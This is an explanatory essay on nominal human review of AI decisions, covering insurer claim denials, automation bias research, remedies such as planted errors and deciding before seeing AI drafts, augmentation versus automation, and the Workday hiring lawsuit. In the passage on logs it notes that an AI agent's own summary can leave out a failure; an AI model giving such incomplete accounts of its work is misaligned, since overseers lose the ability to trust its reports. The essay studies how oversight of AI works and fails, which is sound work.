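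For financial reasons, nobody at Cigna opened the files, but the law still required a doctor to sign. A former executive who helped to conceive the programme said that he and his colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Khan finds that some US bills would let a business avoid disclosing that it used AI on a document, such as a healthcare record, once a person has reviewed it, and warns that a cursory review could then become an "escape clause". Washington State passed a law in 2026 that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Whether it would stop a programme like PxDx depends on what counts as a review, since Cigna's doctors were already signing every denial.

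A human reviewer also makes an automated system more acceptable to the public. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, uses this point to argue against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm for important decisions if a person oversees it. Research shows that people are often bad at this oversight, so the requirement gives false reassurance, and governments can adopt flawed systems that the public might otherwise have refused. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then present evidence that its form of oversight works before it deploys the system.

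The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If the benefits office would have kept its caseworkers deciding claims, the rule has helped bring a worse system into use. If the office would have automated the decisions anyway and dismissed the caseworkers, even a weak reviewer may catch a few errors that would otherwise reach claimants. Green's proposal avoids having to predict which would happen by making evidence a condition of using the system, but that only works if someone can refuse permission when the evidence is poor.

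The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators, although the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

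Something similar happened to Cigna's doctors. A medical director's name was on van Terheyden's letter, and ProPublica named three medical directors and published how many claims each had denied in two months. Khan describes a California bill that would protect healthcare staff from liability when an AI system causes harm.

But the lawsuits don't fit Elish's pattern well. The plaintiffs sued Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than the doctors, and the drivers sued Uber rather than its fraud team. If these companies hoped that individual employees would shield them, it has not worked so far. Blame seems more likely to fall on an operator after a single dramatic accident, when investigators can point to something she did in the last few minutes, than after 300,000 denials made through a process the company set up.

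Motives are also hard to prove, and an organisation can end up with nominal reviewers without wanting them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, review declined after management ordered more output, without anyone needing to decide that it should become a formality. An organisation's response when reviewers disagree with the system is a better guide to what it wants. A company that cares about their judgement would look into the disagreements and perhaps give reviewers more time. If STAT's reporting is accurate, NaviHealth instead tightened the target from 3% to 1%.

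### Someone to appeal to

The usual reply to these criticisms is that even a reviewer who barely looks at a case puts a name on the letter, and gives a court someone to question and a claimant someone to send an objection to. Cigna makes a version of this argument when it says that its medical directors can and would overturn a denial if the patient sends information showing that the test was necessary.

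The two American lawsuits give the reply some support, because a promise of human judgement can give people rights even when the company breaks it. The surviving claims rely heavily on the companies' statements that doctors or clinical staff would decide. If the companies had stated openly in the plan documents that software might refuse a claim, the plaintiffs would have had much less to sue over.

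Very few patients appeal, though, which limits how many errors appeals can correct. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged, however many were wrong. The Hospitalist gives a lower figure of 0.2% for UnitedHealth's policyholders. The bills at Cigna were typically for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew many patients would rather pay than fight.

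An appeal also helps only if the next person reconsiders the case from the start. When van Terheyden first appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He won only when the case went to a reviewer outside the company, seven months after the blood test. He is a physician, and most patients would probably have given up sooner.

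An appeal does not depend on a person having signed the original decision either. The benefits office could tell claimants that software had refused their claim and give them the name of a caseworker who would decide it again from the file. In Europe, this openness would also bring legal protection, because the GDPR gives people subject to certain solely automated decisions the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. If a caseworker instead approves each refusal without reading it, the office can claim that a person made the decision and that these rights do not apply. The claimant would then have to prove that the review was nominal before she could get a real one.

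## Which changes to review make people judge for themselves?

A remedy has to match the cause of the poor review. A caseworker who has answered 200 approval requests in one morning may need fewer of them, but that won't help a colleague who trusts every draft, never learned the housing rules or has a manager who dislikes overrides. Someone also has to measure whether the remedy helps reviewers catch a larger share of the AI's errors, because they can spend longer on each case and feel more responsible for it without finding any more.

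Mitchell and colleagues compiled six groups of remedies for people who oversee AI agents, drawing on research into automation, psychology and interface design.

| Group | Example | Main problem it addresses | Evidence on errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Online experiments, mixed results |
| Decision design | Review a finished batch, not every step | Approval fatigue | Indirect |
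| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors | Unnoticed decline in review | Measures the catch rate, may also raise it |
| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI | Loss of skill | A student experiment on one kind of training |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Approval fatigue | Indirect |
| Role design | Reward careful review | Organisational pressure | Experiments on accountability, mixed results |

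Mitchell and her co-authors did not test these remedies, and they present two forms of monitoring as new proposals. One would track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. They recommend combining several remedies because they doubt that one is enough. That makes sense for an office whose reviewers are both tired and undertrained, but an office that makes five changes at once will not learn which worked.

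### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

To counter automation bias, an office can hide the system's proposal until the caseworker has recorded her own decision. For example, she might read the file, enter "refuse", and then see that the system proposes to grant the claim. Deciding first keeps her from anchoring on the proposal, and the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Recording her first decisions also lets the office check how often she changes a right decision to a wrong one.

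This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgement to make a person think before deciding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

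Each person worked with two versions of the task. Some versions had no AI, and others immediately showed an AI suggestion with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
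|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, people rejected 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36%. They still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Over all the questions, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 56% when they saw the suggestion at once. They must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on these averages, perhaps because some never asked for the advice or stuck to their first answer.

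Chance could explain a difference of that size. If the difference is real, then in an office whose system errs in 3% of cases rather than 25%, the harm from rejecting good advice would be more than eight times the benefit from rejecting bad advice, because there would be few wrong drafts to catch. The three forcing designs also did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

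People tended to do better when the AI's advice was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted less. On average, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction may still end up with the one where reviewers catch fewer errors.

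Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the rate at which these people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient alone, so the evidence that the designs helped one group more depends on the measure that required both choices to be right.

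Later research has not settled whether cognitive forcing works. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI showed its plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. After a first look, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the changes group missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants still thought the questions about changes were more helpful.

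The paper also reports a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people. Contrary to the raw results, the model puts the groups in exactly the reverse order and shows plans with errors as easier to judge than plans without. This may be because the model predicted mistakes rather than correct answers. If so, examining assumptions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group. If the model is correct as printed, the questions made feedback less accurate. The study also doesn't directly test having people decide first, because every participant saw the AI's plan before answering any questions. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and concludes that their effect may depend on the context.

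Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's draft also takes more of their time. A caseworker who decides every claim from the file does all the work she did before the AI was introduced, and the AI becomes a second opinion. If she is short of time, she may enter "grant" for every claim and wait for the draft, in which case the review would still be nominal and would take an extra click.

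### Warnings, explanations and logs

Telling people to check takes much less effort. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. An automated monitor prompted them to respond to events, but it gave six false instructions and missed six events. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

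Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor adding a second crew member made a significant difference. Training students about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, did help them reject false instructions. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.31 for students told only to verify every instruction and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But none of the training significantly reduced the number of events that students missed when the monitor was silent.

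The result for pairs gives an office reason to doubt that requiring a second signature will help. The second student had to solve arithmetic problems while also watching the instruments, much as a busy supervisor has her own work. Each student may also have relied on the other, which a blind second review would prevent.

AI explanations can increase people's agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. If a draft cites the clause in the tenancy agreement that sets the rent, the caseworker can check it in seconds, but if it gives a paragraph of reasons why the claimant's hardship is not exceptional, she still has to read the whole file to know whether that is true. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong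 and that people seldom examine each one closely.

A log helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to read it. An agent's log can be long and technical, so the user may read the agent's own summary instead, which can leave out a failure. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest checking such summaries against the raw log of actions. This can expose an error afterwards and help prevent the next one, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. A fuller log also doesn't give a reviewer the authority to reject anything.

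### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

A caseworker who expects nobody to look at her approvals has less reason to read the files. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as further evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

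Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in flight scenarios, but it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better, regardless of what the researchers had told them. They may have already felt this responsibility from their jobs, in which case requiring them to sign a new form would add little. However, the link between feeling accountable and performing better is a correlation found after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

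Accountability can even make judgement worse, depending on what people think they have to answer for. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, or a reward for rating accurately. Half of all the women heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly. Those who were accountable and knew the supervisor's view gave harsher and less accurate ratings. The study did not involve AI, but a caseworker who believes her manager trusts an AI system has a similar reason to move towards its answer.

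Requiring written reasons is not a reliable remedy either. *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports the result stated in its title, again for judgements made without AI. In the benefits office, the caseworker can also copy her reasons from the draft.

These experiments suggest holding reviewers accountable for whether their decisions were right, as judged by a blind second review, rather than for speed or agreement with the system. The second review has to count false rejections as well as missed errors. Otherwise, a caseworker can protect herself by rejecting any doubtful draft, which would hurt claimants.

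### Planted errors as regular practice

An office can use seeded errors all year, as practice as well as a test. Airports already do something like this with threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or other banned item to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to decide whether to stop the bag. She learns at once whether she caught or missed a projected threat, and the software records the result.

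Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to work on radar monitoring and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. Real weapons are so rare that screeners seldom see one, and a screener who misses one normally never finds out. Projection makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback on their misses. This combination was the only remedy that raised detection in the laboratory research on rare targets.

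The same approach could work for a programmer who approves an agent's commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, adding ten simulated dangerous ones raises the rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%, with only 1% more prompts. She would be told immediately about each one she missed. The extra practice may also make her reject more harmless commands, as it did in the laboratory, so her employer would have to track how often she does that as well as how often she misses dangerous ones.

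The airport records measure how well screeners find projected threats, not real ones. To learn whether practice on projected threats helps screeners find real ones, an airport would have to send real test items through checkpoints with and without projection and compare how many the screeners found. An office could run a similar test by planting errors for half its caseworkers, chosen at random, and using blind second review to see which half caught more of the system's own mistakes.

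Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted draft has an invented claimant with a tidy file, or the errors always concern the residence rule, caseworkers will soon tell one another what to look for. Their test scores will rise while the rate at which they catch real errors stays the same. Mitchell and her co-authors mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An office can reduce the problem by basing its planted errors on real mistakes that it found later, and by changing the planted errors often. If the test scores and the blind review results begin to diverge, the blind review results are more reliable.

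Mitchell and her co-authors also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. They suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Keeping the scores out of pay decisions is fairer, and it also avoids bonuses that partly reward luck, since a few dozen tests cannot reliably rank individual caseworkers.

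### Fewer requests, shorter shifts and work without AI

The inventory's recommended remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often and about larger units of work. An employer can list the actions an agent may take alone, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have the agent present a finished batch of related changes for approval. Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, though nobody knows what share of bad plans they catch.

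Showing people a plan doesn't ensure that they read it. When Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people work with an AI's plan and draft, only four began with the plan. Five concentrated on the draft, and three went back to the plan only when they needed it. A batch of changes can also grow until reviewing it is as tiring as answering the separate requests it replaced, because approving 40 changed files at once saves 39 clicks but leaves almost as much to read.

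Shorter sessions address the fall in attention more directly, but the available figures suggest their benefit would be limited. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. If tiredness caused the whole drop, a cap on prompts might keep the rate near 17%, but reviewers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. If the testers who reached 50 prompts had instead been careless from the start, a cap would not help them. A trial could distinguish between the two explanations by giving half the reviewers a break at a random point and then showing everyone the same dangerous command.

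Removing a competing task may help more than a break. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, linked poor checking to divided attention. It found this complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. An office could give caseworkers an hour to review cases without calls or other interruptions. This is harder for programmers, who often start an agent so that they can do other work while it runs.

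Mitchell and colleagues also propose shifts and rotation, including between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Changing reviewers is easy when claims are separate. In the middle of a long agent task, the new reviewer is less tired but doesn't know what has happened, so the employer has to allow time for a handover.

Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that people may lose when a system drafts everything. No trial has yet shown how much practice a reviewer needs or whether it helps her catch a larger share of errors. The office can also use these practice hours for audits by giving her claims that a colleague has already reviewed, so that her answers serve as a blind second review. If the office has to pay for audits anyway, the practice adds little cost.

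### Five hundred drafts and ten hours

Suppose a team receives 500 drafts a day and has 10 hours to review them. That is 72 seconds per draft, too little time to open most files. If the team reviews only the 100 drafts that seem most likely to be wrong, it has 6 minutes for each, but nobody looks at the other 400.

Whether claimants gain depends on how well the office picks the 100 drafts. Suppose 15 of the 500 drafts are wrong, and caseworkers catch 20% of errors when they spend 72 seconds on a draft and 60% when they spend 6 minutes. These figures are invented, and so is the assumption in the last column that the 100 selected drafts include 9 of the 15 wrong ones.

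| | All 500 drafts | A random fifth | A risk-selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per draft | 72 seconds | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wrong drafts among those reviewed | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Errors left | 12 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Errors left in drafts nobody reviewed | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Carefully reviewing a random fifth of cases catches fewer errors than quickly looking at all of them. With these catch rates, the selected fifth has to contain more than a third of all errors for careful review to catch more. Good selection also makes errors more common in the cases that caseworkers read, 9% instead of 3%, which may help them stay alert.

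The office still needs a way to choose what to check. Faas and colleagues found in workshops that people who oversaw an AI system's grading preferred checking selected answers to checking all of them. They looked for the kinds of answers the AI graded poorly, or concentrated on borderline grades. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which doesn't help find errors. The researchers drew twelve recommendations for designing oversight work from the workshops, but did not measure whether any of them raises the catch rate.

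If the office sends caseworkers only the claims on which the AI has low confidence, they will miss those on which it is confidently wrong. The office should also weigh the harm an error would do. It might send every refusal of housing support to a caseworker, even if the system is usually right about them, because someone wrongly refused could lose her home.

To find out which errors it is missing, the team can spend one of its ten hours each day checking 10 random drafts from the unselected pile, for a total of 200 over 20 working days. If that pile has the 1.5% error rate assumed in the example, the 200 drafts will contain about three errors, and caseworkers who catch 60% should find about two. If the selection is no better than chance, the drafts will contain about six errors, and the caseworkers should find three or four. One month's count could not reliably distinguish these two cases,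 so the office would need several months of results before relying on its selection method.

The office should also tell the people whose claims are among the 400, in their letters, that software alone decided their cases, and explain how to appeal. Under the old arrangement, it could tell every claimant that a person had reviewed the decision, although the reviewer had spent 72 seconds on it.

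## Can a product sold as augmentation replace human judgement?

Companies that sell AI often promise that it will augment people, not replace them. Raisch and Krakowski (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* that IBM has declared that the purpose of its AI is to "augment human intelligence", and that its chief executive at the time, Ginni Rometty, suggested calling the technology "augmented intelligence". They use "automation" for a machine taking over a human task and "augmentation" for people working closely with a machine to perform one.

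Whether a product replaces people depends on whether one counts jobs, tasks or decisions. An employer may end up with fewer jobs, or keep all its staff and give some of their tasks to software. People may also determine fewer of the decisions, even if the staff stays the same.

### Jobs, tasks and decisions

Suppose a benefits office has 20 caseworkers who decide 2,000 claims a month by reading the files. It buys a system that drafts every decision. All 20 caseworkers keep their titles, pay and authority, and they still talk to claimants and sign every letter. A caseworker who approves a correct draft still determines the outcome if she would have changed a wrong one. But when the office plants 100 wrong drafts to test them, the caseworkers approve 86 (an invented figure). Most letters now contain whatever the system proposed, right or wrong, but an employer survey would show no job losses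 at this office.

Another office might use software only to collect payslips and look up the rules, dismiss ten of its 20 caseworkers, and have the other ten decide every claim on the evidence. It would have automated tasks and cut jobs, but people would still decide as many claims as before.

A job can also keep its title while coming to involve more or less judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes a projection in which AI takes over planning from travel agents, leaving them mainly tickets and payments, and takes over accounting from property managers, who keep contract negotiations. The travel agent's job would then involve less judgement and the property manager's more.

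An employer can truthfully promise that none of its staff will lose their jobs to AI and still employ fewer people in the end. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 US businesses that use its Claude models. Only two of the businesses had eliminated a role and let someone go, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on a Hungarian science news site. But two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors. The businesses were all Anthropic's customers and not a representative sample, so other firms may differ.

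Some of the 58 businesses moved people whose work AI had taken over to tasks that it still does badly, such as dealing with clients. Those people kept their jobs, but we can't tell from this who now makes the decisions they used to make. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes one business where managers tried to double the output of expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and the managers considered offering them gift cards. Doubling output in the same hours would have halved the time for each decision, even if every reviewer had kept their job.

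Wu and colleagues warn that headcount can hide the delegation of judgement to AI. Firms in Singapore, for example, have redesigned roles in ways that may leave people with more decisions or fewer. Wu and colleagues propose that organisations record, for each workflow, what the AI may recommend, decide or carry out, where people review or override it, and what happens in unfamiliar cases.

### How augmentation turns into automation

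A product may be accurately labelled "augmentation" at first, but the label can go out of date. Raisch and Krakowski reviewed three business books that advised managers to prefer augmentation to automation, and argue that the two cannot be separated in management. An organisation has to choose between them for a given task at any one moment, but over time each tends to lead to the other.

A company can automate expense claims straight away because it can write down the rules. Nobody can write down complete rules for judging job candidates, so experts have to work with the software first, identifying which of its patterns make sense and which are accidents of the data. If the model becomes reliable enough, the company no longer needs the experts for that task.

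Raisch and Krakowski give two examples. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced HR managers worked with an AI system for a year to find what predicts job performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank then let the system assess candidates on its own. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers spent two years refining a model built on 1.7 million fragrances. The system then took over generating ideas for new formulas.

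Automation can lead back to augmentation too. Symrise's perfumers now enter each customer's requirements into the AI system, choose among its formulas and use it to adjust the doses, so they work with AI both before and after the automated step. Similarly, if a bank begins to need data scientists, its records of past employees will not show who would do well in that role, so people have to rework its hiring model. Raisch and Krakowski warn that an organisation may by then have lost the staff who could do this.

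JP Morgan's HR managers chose the criteria, so their judgement still affects every assessment. But nobody considers the individual candidate during the assessment itself, so someone with an unusual career gets whatever score the criteria produce. HR managers make the final selection, though from the candidates the system suggests.

The argument is conceptual, and its two examples come from published accounts of the companies. It shows that augmentation can lead to automation, but not how often. Raisch and Krakowski also expected people to stay involved in complex management partly because an AI system could do only the task it was trained for. General-purpose language models have since weakened that reason. A buyer should still ask what happens to its reviewers' corrections, because they may later make it possible to do without the reviewers, even if the vendor is right to call the product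 augmentation when selling it.

### Is it 78.7% or 46.2%?

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude and tries to measure how much of that use is augmentation. It sorts conversations into five types, counting directive conversations and feedback loops as automation, and task iteration, validation and learning as augmentation (Anthropic, *Economic Index March 2026 report*, 2026).

Anthropic classified 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts augmentation at 53% for February 2026. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic found automation in 77% of uses in 2025. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified.

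*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) reports a much higher share of augmentation, 78.7% of interactions, based on 3,364 task-level patterns in the index's data. Most of the difference comes from feedback loops, which the paper counts as augmentation.

| Type of conversation | Share in Jadhav and Danve's data | Their grouping | Anthropic's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: the user hands over a task | 21.3% | Automation | Automation |
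| Feedback loop: the user asks for a result, then for changes | 32.5% | Augmentation | Automation |
| Learning: the user asks for explanations | 29.9% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Task iteration and validation (by subtraction) | 16.3% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| **All augmentation** | | **78.7%** | **46.2%** |

With Anthropic's grouping, the same data would show augmentation in a minority of interactions. Jadhav and Danve also do not explain how they weighted the tasks, so a rare task may count as much as a common one.

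Feedback loops can reasonably be grouped either way. In Anthropic's example, a user has Claude edit an email, reads the result, judges it too stiff and asks for a more casual version. A programmer who keeps pasting in error messages and asking for fixes is also in a feedback loop, but may not be judging anything.

Neither percentage shows who determined a decision. If a caseworker has Claude draft a refusal, checks it against the file and discards it, her conversation is directive and counts as automation. If she asks questions about the housing rules and then does whatever the answers imply, her conversation counts as learning, which is a form of augmentation. A system that drafts decisions through a business connection would probably look like automation even if a caseworker later reconsidered every claim, because her review happens outside the conversation.

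Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to measuring judgement by rating conversations from 1 to 5 for how much Claude may decide on its own. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in the company's chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. The choice of product can thus strongly influence whether someone collaborates on a task or hands it over. But the rating doesn't cover what happens after the session, when a blogger may rewrite the whole post or publish it unread.

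### Who rejected the applicants?

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used it and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only provides software and does not make hiring decisions, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

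According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools evaluated and ranked applicants and automatically rejected some of them. Mobley began to suspect that a machine had made the decision when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a recruiter could have decided on Friday afternoon and let the software send the emails overnight.

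The federal court in Northern California has ruled several times on whether the case may continue, but not on whether the tools discriminated:

- In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. It did find it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make the company their agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).
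- In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action over age. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. Mobley had to allege a unified policy, and the court found one in the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".
- In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim go ahead but dismissed a newly added race claim, which the plaintiff had not asked permission to bring, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

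Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson says in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) that the technology looks only at job qualifications. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company also argued that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage older people. That argument could have ended the age claim without anyone examining how employers used the tools. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the collective action, which by then covered about 15,000 people, and that the hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

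Workday's statement and the plaintiffs' allegation could both be true. Suppose an employer sets the software to reject every applicant who scores below 60. The employer, Workday's customer, made the decision in the sense that it chose the rule, but nobody considered any of the people the rule excluded. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). That total does not show how many applications recruiters read, how many they dismissed after a glance at the ranking, and how many nobody saw.

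Even a verdict might not show whether the product replaced human judgement, because the case is about discrimination. A tool can disadvantage older applicants even if a recruiter carefully considers each recommendation. It can also treat every group alike while nobody reads the applications.

### Six conditions for augmentation

Wu and colleagues set six conditions for augmentation, a much stricter standard than the Economic Index uses. An organisation can check value, control and accountability when it introduces a system and at regular reviews, but it needs several years of evidence to judge learning, careers and purpose.

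Applied to Workday's screening tools, with recruiters as the people whose work AI is supposed to augment, the conditions leave most questions open.

| Condition | What it requires | What the lawsuit shows so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | Gains for everyone affected, after counting review and rework | Applicants allege harm; Workday denies it | How many qualified people the tools screen out, and how much time recruiters save |
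| Meaningful human control | People can detect errors, override decisions and carry on if the system fails | Workday says customers decide; plaintiffs allege some automatic rejections | Whether recruiters open applications before rejecting them, and catch planted errors |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people answer for decisions, and errors have a route to correction | Workday disputes responsibility; the court finds it plausible that it acted as an agent | Contracts, settings and records of reconsidered applications |
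| Deepening learning | Staff still develop expertise and judgement | Not at issue | Tests of how well recruiters assess candidates unaided |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and promotion survive | Not at issue | Several years of hiring and promotion records |
| Job purpose | Work stays motivating, and people keep the desirable tasks | Not at issue | Repeated surveys of recruiters |

The answers may also differ between employers. One may use the score only to decide which applications a recruiter reads first, while another rejects everyone below a threshold. The same product would then support judgement at one company and replace it at the other. If the vendor says only that customers decide, a rejected applicant still cannot tell how the employer used her score.

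Wu and colleagues have not tested the six conditions as a set, and the conditions cover more than judgement. A system that leaves every decision to experienced recruiters but removes the junior jobs would fail the condition on career pathways, even though people would still decide, at least until those recruiters retire. Meaningful human control is the condition that matters most for who decides today.

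### When the label is accurate

Many people who use AI at work still make decisions. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that engineers at Anthropic see themselves as managers of AI agents, and that non-technical employees say they do more of the strategic parts of their jobs. In interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person. In the Economic Index, conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations have about one and a half times as many turns as those for the lowest-paid third, so people stay involved in the more valuable tasks. Users who signed up at least six months earlier also iterate with Claude more and hand over less than newer users. This is the opposite of what one would expect if experience taught people to stop thinking, though those who disliked working this way may have left.

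All of this evidence comes from a company that sells AI, and some of it is ambiguous, because Claude may be waiting only because its user is at lunch. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour worked by an employee. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, employees build tools to see and monitor the agents' work.

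When an employee sets an AI agent's goals and checks a sample of its outputs, she keeps some decisions and hands others to the agent. The term "augmentation" fits her choice of goals well, but not the outputs she never checks, which go out as the agent wrote them.

Records of refusals that took effect before anyone opened the file would suggest that the label "augmentation" is misleading. So would tests in which reviewers approve planted errors about as often as correct drafts. Redundancies alone would not show this, since an office can halve its staff and still leave every decision to people. A high approval rate alone would not show it either. If the vendor knew of such records or test results and still advertised that people decide, the label would be deceptive rather than just imprecise.

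A buyer can sometimes spot the problem without a test, by comparing the label with the promised savings. Suppose a vendor tells the benefits office that caseworkers will keep every decision and that the time per claim will fall from 30 minutes to 3. If reading the file takes 10 minutes, the vendor cannot keep both promises. Either caseworkers will keep reading the files and the office will save much less time than promised, or they will approve claims without having read the files.

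## Does nominal review matter if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer?

The strongest objection to worrying about nominal review is that real review can add errors when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose the benefits office's system gets 3% of claims wrong, while its caseworkers, deciding alone, get 8% wrong. If each claim is either granted or refused, the system's errors are unrelated to the caseworkers' errors, and a caseworker overrules every draft she disagrees with, then nearly three in four of her overrides will replace a right decision with a wrong one. Approving every draft unread would lead to fewer errors, and the office could save her time as well by removing the approval step.

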